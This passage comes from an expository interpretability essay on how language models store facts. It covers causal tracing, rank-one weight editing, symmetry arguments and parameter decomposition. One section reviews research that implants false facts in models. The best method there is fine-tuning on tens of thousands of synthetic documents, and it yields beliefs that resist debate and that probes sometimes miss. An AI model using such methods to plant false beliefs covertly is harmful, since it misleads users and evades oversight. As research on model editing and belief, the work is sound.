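Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this seemed to come from the feedforward layers, since restoring the outputs of ten neighboring feedforward layers at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feedforward layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

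They then tried to change a fact by editing one of these layers. If W is the layer's second matrix, they treat the hidden units' activations as a key k and the layer's output Wk as the value stored under that key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they need its key k\*, which is the layer's average activation pattern at the end of the name, and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome". The edited matrix is

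$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix C is the average of kk^⊤ over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and it describes how ordinary text uses the hidden units. Among all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, the edited matrix changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text the least. The change has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row.

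Suppose a layer has two hidden units and one output, with W = (3, 1) and k\* = (1, 1). The output is 4, and we want 6. If ordinary text uses both units equally and independently, the formula adds 1 to each weight. If C instead has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first unit is usually more active, so the formula adds only 0.4 to its weight and 1.6 to the other. The output is still 3.4 + 2.6 = 6, but the edit causes less disturbance to everything else that depends on the first unit.

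After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". Across 7,500 false facts, the edited models preferred the new answer to the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. They gave the right answer for similar subjects 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4 percent. The edits work in only one direction. For example, changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

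### Where a fact is and where to edit it

A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared storage and edit locations in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

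Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there, though they should have if it were best to edit a fact where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

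Tracing had little variation to explain in those two figures, because average scores were above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in scores on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

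They explain this by suggesting that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They searched for the best edit of a model's internal representations at a given location, and found that edits at random locations could change its behavior as effectively as retraining the full model. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the experimenters put the information into the model themselves and could accurately identify where it was stored. They still could not predict from that location where best to intervene to make the model forget it.

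*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), however, selects individual hidden units instead of whole layers and reports better edits than methods based on causal tracing. Hase and colleagues compared only layers, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from finer searches. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), the feedforward circuits that dominate factual tasks tend to stay in place during further training, while attention circuits for skills move. A location found before that training could therefore still be useful for removing a fact but out of date for removing a skill.

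### Do edited facts behave like beliefs?

Someone who came to believe that the actress Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking English would also judge the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" to be true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests whether edited models do the same. Editing methods that nearly always succeeded when the expected answer was the new word itself, such as "English", did much worse when it was "true" or "false". The edits may therefore have taught the models little more than to produce a particular word after a name.

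Inference from an edited fact is harder still. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also predict that people nearby speak Italian. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tests edited facts on questions that require several such steps. One baseline is LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. LoRA's accuracy was 39 percent on two-step questions, 13 percent on three-step questions and 17 percent on four-step questions.

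Edits also change things they shouldn't. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. Some effects on the same subject are desirable, since moving the tower to Rome ought to change its country. Effects on the seemingly unrelated facts are damage, and tests that cover only related subjects often miss them. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cites several findings that repeated edits can undo earlier ones, weaken safety-relevant behavior or make the whole model collapse. Success rates also fall sharply in conditions closer to real use, according to work cited in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026).

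The most thorough comparison is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then measured what they call belief depth:

- To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
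- To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- To test its internal representations, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, and checked how these classified the implanted fact.

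AlphaEdit, a newer method for editing specific weights, did poorly on all of this. Stating the fact in the prompt produced answers that generalized well, but the models abandoned them under pressure. The best method was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that presupposed the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Models trained this way usually kept the belief in debates and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

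The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which accepts only single-sentence facts, so Slocum and colleagues had to split a story of several paragraphs into single sentences. Still, the method that produced the most belief-like results doesn't involve locating the fact in the weights.

Document training also had limits. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods missed the most plausible ones and caught most of the rest. So even a successful implant can count as a belief by some of these criteria but not others.

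### The same edit in a symmetric copy

Suppose someone edits a symmetric copy of the model instead of the original. Let Q describe the change to the edited layer's hidden units, and P the change to the residual stream. In practice, Q can reorder the units (or rescale them, if they are ReLUs), and P can rotate the stream. A key k in the original becomes Qk in the copy, and a value v becomes Pv. The copy's matrix must therefore be

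$$W' = PWQ^{-1}$$

The covariance matrix becomes C′ = QCQ^⊤, because it is an average of products of keys. If the target value also changes to Pv\*, the two parts of the edit become

$$(C'^{-1}k'_*)^{\top} = (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}Q^{-1}, \qquad v'_* - W'k'_* = P\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The denominator of Λ stays the same, since Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in it. Multiplying the parts together gives

$$\Delta W' = P\,\Delta W\,Q^{-1}$$

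The edited copy has the matrix P(W + ΔW)Q⁻¹, so it is a symmetric copy of the edited original. The same edit can be made in every copy, but it changes different numbers.

Suppose the units in the example with W = (3, 1) are ReLUs, and we double the first one's activation. The resulting copy has W′ = (1.5, 1) and k′\* = (2, 1), and the first diagonal entry of C′ is 16. The formula now adds 0.2 and 1.6 to the weights instead of 0.4 and 1.6. This is the same edit, because the first unit is twice as active. Without the covariance matrix, the edits would differ. The formula would add (1, 1) to the original's weights and (0.8, 0.4) to the copy's, which is equivalent to adding (1.6, 0.4) to the original's.

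This assumes that the target value rotates with the stream, and in the published method it generally doesn't. Meng and colleagues search for v\* with up to 20 steps of Adam, whose steps don't rotate with the gradient. Adam's first step moves every entry that has a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives a step in the direction (−1, −1). In a rotated copy where the same gradient is (5, 0), the step goes in the direction (−1, 0), directly opposite the gradient. The two searches therefore diverge immediately and may end at values that don't correspond.

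*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that plain gradient descent avoids this problem, and *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) makes the same point about transformers with rotated residual streams. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures the difference on a small matrix-fitting task. During the first 40 steps, reordering entries or flipping their signs changed Adam's path only by rounding error. General rotations changed its parameters by up to 91 percent of their size, measured after converting back to the original coordinates, and changed the final fitted matrix by about a third. Gradient descent and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all entries showed only rounding error in both cases. An editor who wants the same result in every rotated copy could use either method to find v\*. Reordering the hidden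 units does not cause this problem, even with Adam, because it leaves the residual stream unchanged.

### Which claims about location survive?

We can test any claim about where a model keeps a fact by asking whether it would still be true in a symmetric copy.

| Claim | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing this hidden unit makes the model forget the answer | Yes | The unit may have a new number, but removing it has the same effect |
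| This head's query-key product gives these attention scores | Yes | Changes inside the head cancel, and a rotation of the stream leaves the scores alone |
| Restoring the stream at layer 15 brings the answer back | Yes | Copying a whole vector has the same effect in any coordinates |
| The fact depends on unit 1,407 | No | Reordering gives the unit another number |
| The fact is in the largest weights | No | Rescaling can make the same weights small |
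| The fact uses only a few nonzero weights | No | Rotating the stream can fill in the zeros |

"Removing" a unit here means setting its activation to zero, which works for ReLU and GELU. For a sigmoid unit with reversed signs, the equivalent is setting the activation to one.

A claim that fails the test can still be useful to someone who has the file, much as a page number is useful to readers with the same edition of a book. But it describes that file, not what all the copies share. Layer numbers are more reliable than unit numbers because none of the known symmetries moves a computation from one layer to another. A claim about a layer can still be wrong, as Hase and colleagues' results show, and a retrained model could use a different layer for the same fact.

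### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

The searches so far looked for facts in units, heads or layers. Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights that need not coincide with any of these. It writes the network's whole parameter list as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A small matrix shows how this can work:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

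The matrix maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) entirely through the left component, and (1, −1) to itself entirely through the right one. Subtracting the right component changes all four weights, but it leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged and reduces the output for (1, −1) to (0, 0), so two mechanisms that share every weight can still be separated.

The attribution-based version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then trains the sum of the most important components to reproduce the network's output, while penalizing high-rank components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also requires that the components add up to the original weights and that each input needs few of them, but it tests which ones are necessary by randomly weakening the others.

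Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and trained a second network to give each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every token. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other such pieces. The training includes both random combinations and combinations that an adversary chooses to do the most damage.

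Removing all the unimportant components at once would be too easy a test. Someone could pass it by inventing a separate component for each training text, with each component reproducing the right output for its text alone. This lookup table would reveal nothing about how the network works. The lookup table fails when unneeded components can stay switched on, because they interfere with the one that is needed.

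Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many subcomponents had a recognizable role, such as responding to opening brackets or to forms of "to be". Those in attention layers usually spread over several heads. The model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing two subcomponents cut this to 0.046 and shifted the model toward other closing symbols such as ")", so it apparently still represented that something had to be closed, but not what.

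The decomposition is far from perfect. With only the subcomponents marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. By removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents, an adversary could do moderate damage with 20 optimization steps and wreck the output with 160.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to isolating single facts. Programmers usually abbreviate the software libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model, the paper's method found 248 subcomponents involved in completing these abbreviations, some of them specific to one library. Removing the library-specific subcomponents made the model unable to complete either abbreviation but hardly changed its predictions on other text.

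The parts found this way aren't necessarily the best places to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces, but LoRA did this with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. They also chose the example because it looked easy. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tried editing a model through a single unit of a related decomposition. A rank-one edit based directly on the activations for the target prompt, much like Meng and colleagues', better balanced changing the target with preserving everything else. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes comparing such edits with the removal of an equal number of random components, which would at least show whether the choice of components matters.

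### Is this the hidden encoding?

Parameter decomposition handles symmetry well. If UV^⊤ is a subcomponent of W, then the corresponding subcomponent in the copy is PUV^⊤Q⁻¹, which has the same rank and the same effect when removed. Rescaling does change one minor training penalty, which depends on the size of the leftover weights, but the main requirements concern only the outputs and how many subcomponents each input needs.

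A harder problem is that the same weights can be decomposed in different ways. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model repeatedly with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use was more stable, and stayed about the same when they made between half and four times as many available. They suspect that there may be a space of equally good sets of mechanisms rather than a single true set.

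The method matters to Ramsey and colleagues' argument mainly because it shows that shared weights don't rule out discrete parts. All four weights in the small matrix above take part in both answers, just as Network A's hidden units take part in all of its answers, but an edit can still erase one answer and leave the other. The numpy result shows something similar in a trained language model, which in this respect resembles the word processor in Ramsey and colleagues' example.

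However, most known subcomponents respond to kinds of words or punctuation, not to whole propositions of the kind a model might believe, and predicting one closing bracket involved 158 of them. Nobody has shown that removing a few subcomponents deletes a fact from all the inferences that should depend on it, the standard Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts.

Causal importance also seems to provide a test of whether a belief is active or idle in a given inference, because a component with importance 0 is idle on that input, but the result can be arbitrary when either of two beliefs would be enough. Suppose that Inspector Clouseau's beliefs about the train and the hotel each have a component, and either component is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. Removing both would block the inference, so at least one must count as important. Since the method minimizes the number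 of important components, only one would count, and the definition doesn't determine which.
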